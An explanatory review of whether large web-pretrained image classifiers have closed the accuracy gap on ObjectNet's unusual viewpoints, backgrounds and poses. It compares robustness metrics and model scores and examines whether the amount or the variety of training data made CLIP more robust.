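# Do larger, web-trained vision models still fail on unusual viewpoints, backgrounds and partly hidden objects?

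## What the gaps are and how to tell whether they have closed

Image classification means naming the object in a photograph. Through the 2010s, researchers measured progress on this task with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images. A classifier computes a score for each class from the pixels and answers with the highest-scoring class. Its accuracy is the share of test images for which that answer matches the label.

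High accuracy on ImageNet did not guarantee that a model could recognize objects at unusual angles or in unusual places. When a chair on a bed is photographed from above, the seat hides the legs, the backrest shrinks to a strip, and there are sheets where a floor would normally be. People have little trouble with such pictures, but classifiers of the 2010s often got them wrong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues reported in *ObjectNet* (2019) that the leading models' accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet when they were tested on household objects that paid workers had photographed at random angles in random rooms.

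The chair picture has an unusual viewpoint (where the camera stands) and an unusual background. Each of these is a factor, meaning a property of the picture that can vary while the object stays the same. Other factors are pose (how the object is turned in space), orientation (how it is rotated within the flat picture), object size, lighting and occlusion (when something hides part of the object).

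Training pictures cover these factors badly because people take most online photographs to share them, and few people share an overhead shot of a chair on a bed. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large library of 3D objects, criticizes ImageNet because its subjects mostly face the camera in a standard orientation. Objects also tend to appear in the same settings, such as kettles on stoves and floss in bathrooms (Axios, *An obstacle course to make AI better*, 2019). Collecting more pictures can only partly fix this, since even millions of images cannot show every object in every orientation and setting, as MIT News' article on ObjectNet, *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*, points out.

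### A missing ability or a missing cue

Seen from above, a chair can look like a square of wood. A classifier may miss it because the chairs in its training pictures all had visible legs and an upright back.

The model may also have learned to rely on the chair's surroundings. If most chairs in the training set stood on a floor beside a table, the floor and table predict the label nearly as well as the legs do, and moving the chair to a bed removes both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on pictures similar to the training set but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once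 the shapes moved, because it had learned the corners. Testing only on the same layout could not have revealed this, since shape and corner both gave the right answer on every picture.

A model that lacks an ability needs pictures that teach it, but a model that relies on a shortcut may already have plenty of pictures. More will help only if the misleading cue is weaker in the new ones. If people all over the web also photograph chairs next to tables, a billion web photographs will repeat the correlation. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts do not vanish when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

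The two causes often mix, and a single error doesn't reveal which one produced it. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separates them more clearly by looking at the data instead of the model. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the test set reverses this. The training set already contains every type of picture in the test set, so lack of exposure can't explain the errors, and a misleading cue is the likely cause. Now suppose all the training photographs were taken by day and all the test photographs at night. Every test picture is then of a new type, and the model has to extrapolate. The overhead chair on a bed can involve both problems.

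### Pretraining, zero-shot classification and fine-tuning

Most current image models are pretrained on a large, general collection of images before being adapted to a particular task. Pretraining produces an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers). "Web-scale" pretraining uses hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web.

The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has a second encoder for text. At each training step, the two encoders process 32,768 images and their captions, and the weights are adjusted so that each image and its own caption get similar vectors while the roughly one billion mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. Many later models follow this recipe and are called "CLIP-style".

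A CLIP-style model can classify pictures without any training on the task, an approach called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a chair" or "a photo of a backpack". The text encoder turns each text into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The model then picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled training images.

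To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers often freeze its weights and train only a single linear layer that maps its vectors to class labels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses this method for models such as DINOv1, which have no text encoder and so cannot classify zero-shot. Fine-tuning instead continues training the whole network on labelled pictures from the new task.

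These choices can change the conclusion about the same encoder. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's frozen vectors using ImageNet's training labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven test sets of differently collected photographs fell slightly. They could not say with confidence whether the gain came from cues specific to ImageNet.

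Cohen-Wang and colleagues later offered a partial one, starting from a simple linear classifier. Let *W* be the set of directions in which the fine-tuning pictures vary. If all of them show daylight, the direction "day to night" lies outside *W*. Pretraining supplies the starting weights *w*<sub>init</sub>, and gradient descent on the fine-tuning data then ends at

*ŵ* = *w*\* + (the part of *w*<sub>init</sub> perpendicular to *W*),

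where *w*\* lies inside *W* and depends on the fine-tuning data alone. Inside *W*, then, pretraining leaves no trace. Outside it, the fine-tuning data never touch the starting weights and pretraining decides everything. A shortcut that the fine-tuning data teach sits inside *W*, so better starting weights cannot remove it.

Real networks are not linear, so they checked the idea on ImageNet. They tinted the training pictures with colours that matched the labels, then broke the match at test time. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP and another pretrained model did about as well as models trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy, so pretraining had not helped. With tints that never occurred in training, or with pictures flipped top to bottom, the pretrained models did clearly better. In a set of celebrity portraits where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, fine-tuning CLIP on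 the full set to recognise blond hair did little to stop it from using gender as a cue. Fine-tuning on 64 pictures, half of them copies with only the hair colour edited, gave good accuracy and robustness.

This is fairly strong evidence about fine-tuned models. It is weaker evidence about zero-shot models, which never see the biased task data and can pick up shortcuts only from the web. Radford and colleagues warned that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading cues that the web data and the test set share. Some kinds of images are also rare in web data. CLIP read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a simple statistical model working on raw pixels, and a search of its 400 million training images found almost none resembling those digits.

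### What "scale" can mean

The "scale" of a model can mean its number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), the number of training examples, or the compute used in training. These usually grow together from one model generation to the next, so it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement. Some model families do separate them. The eight original CLIP models span an almost hundredfold range of compute but were all trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs, so comparing them cannot show what more data would do.

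A vision model's parameter count can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), an encoder with 840 million parameters scored 74.68% at labelling every pixel of outdoor scenes, while one with 3.0 billion scored 66.05%. The smaller encoder was pretrained on images without labels and the larger one on images labelled by class. Their architectures also differ, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to pretraining.

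More training data does not necessarily mean more varied data. Another hundred million photographs of chairs seen from the front would not show a model how chairs look from above. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, point to earlier experiments that discarded training images at random, which shrinks the set without changing its mix. Models trained on the smaller sets were only as accurate on unusual images as their accuracy on usual images predicted. Even a very large set does not guarantee accuracy above that prediction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested two networks that both used Google's collection of 300 million images and found one 1.1 points above this kind of prediction and the other 0.23 points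 below it.

### Three measures, and why they disagree

The plainest measure of a gap is the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = accuracy on usual images − accuracy on unusual images.

A model's accuracy on unusual images is easy to read and answers a practical question, but it mixes robustness with general skill. Taori and colleagues compare one model that scores 80% on usual images and 75% on unusual ones with another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, even though its accuracy drops nearly three times as much.

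Effective robustness is their way of taking general skill out. They first collect many reference models that had no special treatment and plot each one's accuracy on unusual images against its accuracy on usual images. The points fall close to a smooth curve, β, which gives the accuracy on unusual images that one should expect from a model with a given accuracy on usual ones. Then

effective robustness = accuracy on unusual images − β(accuracy on usual images).

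A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. To fit the curve, researchers transform each accuracy *x* into its logit, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and draw a straight line through the transformed points. The logit stretches the scale near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them.

The third measure compares errors instead of accuracies:

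error ratio = error rate on images with the factor ÷ error rate on a comparison set.

A ratio of 1 means that the factor adds no errors. The ratio depends on the comparison set, so a report has to state which set it uses. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), which provides human labels for factors such as pose and occlusion in ImageNet photographs, divides by the error rate on the whole test set. The example below divides by the error rate on the usual images.

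In this invented example, a small model scores 80% on usual images and 60% on unusual ones, and a large model scores 95% and 88%. The baseline curve passes through the small model's scores and predicts that the large model will score 85% on unusual images.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on usual images | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy on unusual images | 60% | 88% |
| Accuracy drop | 20 points | 7 points |
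| Error ratio | 40 ÷ 20 = 2 | 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 |
| Baseline prediction for unusual images | 60% | 85% |
| Effective robustness | 0 | +3 points |

Whether the gap has closed depends on the measure. The accuracy drop on unusual images shrank from 20 points to 7, so by that measure about two thirds of the gap has closed. By the error ratio, the gap has widened, because the large model makes 75% fewer mistakes on usual images but only 70% fewer on unusual ones. Effective robustness separates the improvement that comes with general accuracy from any improvement beyond it. The curve predicts a drop of 10 points for a model with the large model's accuracy on usual images, so 10 of the 13 points of improvement came with general accuracy and the other 3 are extra.

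The 12% error rate matters most for deploying the model. The ratio is the number to look at, with caution, for whether the model still has a specific weakness on odd viewpoints. Because both error rates are small, changing a handful of pictures can shift the ratio a lot, and a few wrong labels in the test set can also shift it.

The measures disagree with a baseline fitted to real models too, not just with the invented numbers. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fitted a line relating the ImageNet accuracy of ImageNet-trained models to their average accuracy on several unusual test sets. On the logit scale, the line has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. A model on that line scores about 39% on the unusual sets when it scores 80% on ImageNet, and about 68% when it scores 95%. Between those two cases, the drop shrinks from 41 points to 27, the error ratio rises from 3.0 to 6.4, and effective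 robustness stays at zero.

Measurements of effective robustness depend on which images are chosen as "usual". Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned photographs from a collection called YFCC. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the usual test set, but the ImageNet models did when the usual test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the usual test set differed from its training data, because its score on that set was lower, and so was the score predicted for it on unusual images. When Shi and colleagues predicted from both test sets at once, the apparent advantage of CLIP-style models shrank. An effective robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing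 which usual test set was used.

All three measures are also net figures. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the unusual images are altered copies of the usual ones, the accuracy drop equals the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. A model whose accuracy drops 7 points may have lost 7% of the images and gained none, or lost 10% and gained 3%. The second model is less steady, because the alteration changes whether it is right on 13% of the images rather than 7%.

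None of these measures identifies the cause of a gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined which parts of each picture drove CLIP's answers on an existing benchmark designed to expose reliance on backgrounds. CLIP made many more errors on the hard half than on the easy half, but the share of errors that could be traced to the background was nearly the same in both. Finding the cause requires changing the picture itself. An experiment in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the background with plain grey without changing the object. Most models got worse, which suggests that they had been using the background, while the strongest ones improved.

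## How much of the ObjectNet accuracy drop has been recovered

Replacing a background with grey isolates one factor, but the result is no longer an ordinary photograph. Barbu and colleagues wanted real photographs in which neither the room nor the angle helped identify the object, so they hired 5,982 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to take the pictures at home.

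For each photograph, software randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 object poses, which Barbu and colleagues call rotations. The worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation turned the box to the required pose. The worker then turned the real object to match. Workers never saw an example picture, because one might have steered them towards a particular kind of chair. They usually got within about 20 degrees of the requested pose.

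Barbu and colleagues threw out almost half of the 95,824 photographs, many because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 classes of household object, with about 160 pictures per class. ImageNet also includes 113 of these classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet-trained classifier on them without further training. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its pictures to adjust a model's parameters.

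### The original drop and its three parts

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own pictures of those classes. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap hardly changed. ResNet-152 (2016) got 29% of the ObjectNet pictures right.

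Training on a few ObjectNet pictures did not fix the problem. Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on the dataset and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points.

Barbu and colleagues then split ResNet-152's results by factor. The gap between the best and worst settings was 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These gaps sum to 50 points, more than the whole drop, so they can't be separate shares of it. The method also inflates them, because it ranks the rooms from best to worst within each class before averaging over classes, and the "best room" can differ between classes. With about 40 pictures per class in each room and 29% accuracy, chance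 alone would put roughly 10 to 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms, even for a network that ignored backgrounds.

Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels when they kept only the better-performing settings. That result has the same weakness, since choosing settings by their scores favors those that did well by chance. The three controls very probably explain much of the drop, but the experiment is a poor guide to how much each contributed.

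### Cropping to the object

Some of the drop had little to do with viewing angles. ImageNet pictures usually show one object, while an ObjectNet picture of a banana may also show a counter, a mug and a toaster. A classifier that answers "toaster" is marked wrong even though the picture contains one. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and showed six older networks only what was inside the box.

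Cropping the pictures to the object raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over Barbu and colleagues' published figures. The gain was 20 to 30 points over the lower accuracy that Borji's own code gave on the full pictures, so the size of the recovery depends on which baseline is used. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Removing everything outside the object's outline raised accuracy further.

Cropping removes neighbouring objects and most of the background, and it also makes the object larger in the network's input. Borji's gain from cropping can't be credited to any one of these changes. Cropping leaves the object's pose and the viewpoint unchanged, so they don't explain the gain. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), the preliminary version of Borji's study, put the remaining gap at 15 points or more, even on the most generous assumption about the gain from cropping.

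### Scores from 2021 to 2025

The next big improvement came from web-scale pretraining of fairly standard networks, although Barbu and colleagues had expected it to come from new architectures that dealt directly with viewpoint, rotation and background. Most of the zero-shot scores below come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compares Meta's Perception Encoder (PE) with the strongest earlier models. The CLIP row comes from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which gives the original model a slightly higher ImageNet score than OpenAI reported.

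| Model | Parameters of image encoder (billions) | Input width (pixels) | Training images (billions) | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 classes | ObjectNet, 313 classes | ImageNet minus ObjectNet (113) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 (2021) | 0.3 | 336 | 0.4 | 76.6% | 72.3% | – | 4.3 |
| CoCa (2022) | 1.0 | 576 | 4.8 | 86.3% | 82.7% | – | 3.6 |
| LiT-22B (2023) | 21.7 | 224 | 15 | 85.9% | 87.6% | – | −1.7 |
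| InternVL-C (2023) | 5.5 | 224 | 5 | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% | 2.6 |
| EVA 18B (2024) | 17.5 | 224 | 2 | 83.8% | 82.2% | – | 1.6 |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 (2025) | 0.1 | 224 | 10 | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 4.6 |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 (2025) | 0.3 | 384 | 10 | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% | −1.3 |
| SigLIP 2 g (2025) | 1.1 | 384 | 10 | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% | −3.0 |
| PE L (2025) | 0.3 | 336 | 5.4 | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% | −1.2 |
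| PE G (2025) | 1.9 | 448 | 5.4 | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% | −2.8 |

Taken at face value, the last column shows that the drop has gone and that the best models now do slightly better on the unusual pictures. The gain in accuracy is real, with the error rate on the shared-class pictures falling from 71% for ResNet-152 to 12% for PE G.

The last column is calculated differently from the original drop of 40 to 45 points. Barbu and colleagues compared accuracy on the same 113 classes in both datasets. Here the ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes, while a zero-shot model tested on the ObjectNet subset chooses among only 113 names, which is easier. Mistakes in ImageNet's labels also lower the scores of very good models. A negative number in that column is therefore weak evidence that unusual angles and backgrounds no longer reduce accuracy.

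A gap reappears when the same encoders are tested with linear classifiers. Siméoni and colleagues trained these classifiers on the frozen encoders using ImageNet's labels, then tested them on ObjectNet. PE G scored 89.3% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ObjectNet, a drop of 9.1 points, and its error rate was 1.9 times as high on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 g dropped 10.5 points and EVA 18B dropped 16. The largest PE model therefore shows no drop when its classes are defined by text, but a drop of about nine points when they are defined by ImageNet's photographs. With the nine-point figure, roughly four fifths of the original 40 to 45 point drop has been recovered, though the two comparisons do not use quite the same classes.

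Models can make this recovery without training on captions. DINOv3, which Meta trained on images alone, scored 88.4% on ImageNet and 79.0% on ObjectNet in the same test. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 87.3% and 66.4%. The gap between them was about 1 point on ImageNet but almost 13 on ObjectNet, so ImageNet accuracy gave little indication of how much they differed on unusual pictures. Similarly, in the zero-shot table, CoCa beats PE G by 0.9 points on ImageNet but trails it by 5.5 on ObjectNet.

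All of these scores date from 2025 or earlier. There seems to be no published ObjectNet score for an encoder released in 2026, or for any of that year's multimodal language models (language models that also take images, usually through a pretrained image encoder). The older scores are not a safe substitute for the missing ones. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) connected three image encoders of the same size to frozen language models, training only a small connecting module. The higher an encoder's zero-shot accuracy, the worse the combined model performed.

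### Did more parameters do it?

Several comparisons in the table suggest that larger networks alone do not explain the smaller drop. SigLIP 2 L/16 has 0.3 billion parameters and scores 84.4% on ObjectNet, while EVA 18B has 17.5 billion and scores 82.2%. Some of that difference comes from input resolution, since SigLIP 2 L/16 takes pictures 384 pixels wide and this version of EVA takes pictures 224 pixels wide. But Bolya and colleagues also list EVA at 336 pixels, where it scores 83.6%, and PE L scores 84.7% at the same width with about one fifty-eighth of the parameters.

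The difference in training data remains a possible explanation, because PE L was trained on 5.4 billion different images and EVA on 2 billion. Distillation also complicates the comparison. Bolya and colleagues finished PE L by training it to reproduce the outputs of a larger network, PE G, so some of its ability may have depended on training a large network first.

ObjectNet accuracy has improved since 2021 even among models of the same size. Siméoni and colleagues compared text-matching models whose encoders all have 0.3 billion parameters (the "L" size) and divide each picture into 576 patches. OpenAI's CLIP scores 72.3% on ObjectNet, EVA-02-CLIP 78.5%, SigLIP 2 84.4% and PE 84.7%. That is a gain of 12 points, compared with 7 points on ImageNet over the same sequence. Over that time, the training sets grew from 400 million images to several billion, and the training methods also changed.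 Experiments that vary only the data would be needed to tell whether the amount or the variety of those images matters more.

Adding parameters does help when the training data stay the same. SigLIP 2 g has almost four times as many parameters as SigLIP 2 L/16, with the same training images and input width, and scores 3.6 points higher on ObjectNet. The DINOv3 family covers more model sizes. Siméoni and colleagues distilled several smaller networks from their largest one and tested them all with linear classifiers. The ImageNet scores here use corrected labels.

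| DINOv3 encoder | Parameters | ImageNet (corrected labels) | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0% | 50.9% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3% | 78.6% |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.4% | 79.0% |

As DINOv3 networks grow from 21 million to 300 million parameters, ObjectNet accuracy rises by 24 points and ImageNet accuracy by 3. Small networks can evidently learn ImageNet-style pictures almost as well as large ones, but they do much worse on unusual pictures. The last step, to 7 billion parameters, makes the network eight times larger and adds only 0.4 points on ObjectNet. This doesn't show that Meta could have skipped training the 7B network, because all the smaller ones learned from it. Size alone doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. Web-DINO, which also has 7 billion parameters and also learned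 from images without captions, scores 69.7% on ObjectNet, 9 points below DINOv3.

Extra parameters can also be wasted on the text encoder. Bolya and colleagues saw no benefit from enlarging PE's, and a 2026 paper is titled *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*.

Higher resolution helps if the network has learned to use it. When Siméoni and colleagues doubled the input width from 256 to 512 pixels, ObjectNet accuracy rose from 59.3% to 65.2% for a large convolutional network distilled from DINOv3, but fell from 55.0% to 47.7% for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet-22k labels. The gain fits Borji's result, since putting more pixels on a small object has some of the same effect as cropping to it. Higher resolution also helped on other tasks in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which ranked encoders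 by their average score on eleven tests of question answering and captioning. With the same language model, two smaller SigLIP 2 encoders at 512 pixels beat the largest one at 384 by less than a point.

Training methods also contributed. Bolya and colleagues improved the training of an L-size network step by step, using a fixed set of 2.3 billion images and a fixed compute budget. Randomly cropping, mirroring and changing the brightness and colour of the training pictures added 2.4 points on ObjectNet, but only 0.7 to the average over six test sets that included ObjectNet and ImageNet. They concluded that accuracy on ImageNet grows more with data, while accuracy on unusual pictures can also grow with better training methods.

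Training on video also helped. After a short round of training on 17 million videos, with only their titles and descriptions as text, a development version of PE rose from 85.8% to 87.1% on ObjectNet, while its ImageNet accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.2%. Videos often show an object from several sides, which could explain the gain, but Bolya and colleagues did not test this.

### Reasons for caution about the 88%

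The models score higher on the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet than on all 313 ObjectNet classes. Bolya and colleagues also tested the full set because the shared subset rewards a model for doing well on ImageNet's classes in particular. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 79.0% for PE G, from 80.6% to 67.2% for InternVL-C and from 73.6% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2 B/16, so the weaker models lost more. The extra errors may not come from unusual viewpoints, though. With 313 names to choose from, a model has to separate a mug from a drinking cup and a cork from a bottle stopper, and some of those pictures would be hard to label from any angle.

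ObjectNet is also easy in some respects. Barbu and colleagues left the objects near the centre of the picture and rarely let anything cover them, so a high score is almost no evidence that a model can recognise partly hidden objects. Workers could photograph only things they owned and could safely move, which rules out most large, fixed or dangerous objects. Some objects are hard to place in some poses, so pose still correlates somewhat with class.

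The test pictures have been public since 2019, so they may also have ended up in web training sets. Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every picture so that anyone could look for copies. OpenAI gathered CLIP's training images before ObjectNet came out, so leakage can't explain CLIP's 72.3%, but it could have raised the scores of later models.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a broader version of this worry, that CLIP does well because its training data contains close lookalikes of the test pictures. The test sets they considered included ObjectNet. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every image from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, that was even closer to the test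 picture, and retrained a small CLIP model on the rest. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close lookalikes cannot be the main source of CLIP's accuracy on unusual pictures. However, this result is for a 2021 collection, and SigLIP 2 learned from about 25 times as many images.

Leakage can also happen through developers' choices. Bolya and colleagues tuned PE's training method to raise its average score on six test sets, including ObjectNet. They didn't train PE on ObjectNet pictures, but they used scores on those pictures to help decide which changes to adopt. This probably raises PE's score a little without much affecting the broad trend, since SigLIP 2 g scores almost the same.

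People still do better. Barbu and colleagues put human accuracy at about 95%, a preliminary figure based on asking seven annotators which objects were in a scene. PE G makes about four times as many errors on the full 313 classes, though the human task was not quite the same. The human figure also isn't a fixed upper limit. Borji found many ObjectNet pictures hard even for people, and the mistakes that Barbu and colleagues' annotators shared came mostly from unusual examples of a class or from viewpoints that hid the object's shape.

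In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) argue that progress towards human-level recognition is difficult to judge without an absolute measure of how hard a picture is. They propose using the shortest time a person needs to see a picture to name the object correctly. According to MIT News' *Image recognition accuracy*, they measured this by showing people ImageNet and ObjectNet pictures for varying lengths of time.

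The largest gap in the evidence is how modern models' accuracy varies with room, viewpoint and pose. Every ObjectNet picture is labelled with all three, so repeating the 2019 breakdown on a modern encoder would take little more than sorting its answers, but nobody appears to have published one. In the nearest equivalent, which uses other pictures, Agarwal and colleagues found that changes of viewpoint and object size hurt large CLIP-style models most. Without a breakdown by viewpoint, an average of 88% could come from a model that is right 88% of the time from every viewpoint, or from one that scores 95% from the side, 93% at 45 degrees and 76% from above.

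## Whether the amount or the variety of training data made CLIP more robust

The models in the ObjectNet comparison differ in several ways, so we can't tell from their scores what closed the gap. Researchers have studied the cause most closely in CLIP, because it broke a long-standing pattern. Among models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet had predicted accuracy on unusual images quite well. ResNet-101, a standard network, made five times as many mistakes on seven sets of unusual images as on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues found that their largest CLIP model, which matches ResNet-101 on ImageNet, did far better on the unusual images. All their zero-shot models were much more accurate on unusual images than the pattern predicts, so they had high effective robustness. They shrank the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and the unusual images by up to 75%.

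That comparison couldn't show why CLIP was more robust, because its training differed from ResNet-101's in several ways. CLIP had about 300 times as many training images, collected from all over the web, and it learned from captions instead of class labels.

### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the mix of images, the use of language in training, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with their captions.

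They ruled out the number of images as the explanation based on earlier experiments. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained networks on random subsets of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. Training on fewer images lowered accuracy on both the usual test set and a newly collected one, but every model stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies.

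If 1% of ten million pictures are taken from above, about 1% of a random half will be too. A model trained on that half is trained on fewer pictures of every kind, but in about the same proportions. It becomes less accurate on both ordinary chairs and chairs seen from above. The line's prediction for chairs seen from above falls along with the model's accuracy on ordinary ones, so effective robustness stays the same while accuracy drops.

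The close correlation between the two accuracies is an observed pattern, and it has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found one in tissue slides from several hospitals, where networks with 95% accuracy on the usual slides scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on slides from a new hospital.

To test the effect of language on robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the name of the correct class for 94% of the images. They trained the same image encoder either CLIP-style on the captions or as an ordinary classifier on the labels. Both versions used the same images, so any difference in robustness would have to come from the training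 method.

The table shows some of the results. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
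| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

Fang and colleagues concluded that models trained on captions and models trained on labels follow roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. A fair comparison is between models with similar ImageNet accuracy, and the caption model's accuracy is about halfway between those of the two models trained on labels for 30% and 40% of the images. Compared with the midpoint of those two models' scores, the caption model is slightly worse on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but about 2 points better on ObjectNet. The evidence that language doesn't add robustness is therefore a little weaker for unusual viewpoints and backgrounds than for drawings, though all these models are too weak for 2 points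 to mean much. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3% without adding effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, taking language out of training on YFCC, a dataset of 14.8 million captioned photographs on which CLIP models are robust. They started with an encoder trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million images, and fine-tuned the encoder on those labels without using a language model. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unusual sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The captions still helped by supplying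 the labels, but the encoder became about as robust as CLIP without learning from whole sentences.

The prompts did not matter either. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred variations of the class names and the phrases around them. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random answers had the same effect. This happens because of how effective robustness is measured. On the line fitted in *Interpreting CLIP*, a model that scores 80% on ImageNet scores 39.3% on unusual images. If it answered at random half the time, it would score about 40% on ImageNet and 19.6% on unusual images. The line gives only 14.2% for a model that scores 40% on ImageNet, so the damaged model would appear to have gained 5.4 points of effective robustness.

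Models pretrained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness, so the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the remaining explanation, the mix of training images, was almost the only cause.

Work at Google supports the idea that captions aren't essential. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues used a network trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images. They matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's so that the network could classify ImageNet pictures without training on them. It was about 5 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but had the same effective robustness. Whether language matters isn't fully settled, though. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) cites evidence that caption-trained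 models transfer better to new tasks than SimCLR models when the training set is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent.

### Mixing sources and adding images

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested whether combining sources of training data makes CLIP more robust. They used six sources of captioned images, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and trained CLIP models on each, with at most 15 million images in most experiments. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on drawings, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Reddit users may photograph their belongings at home much as ObjectNet's workers did, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

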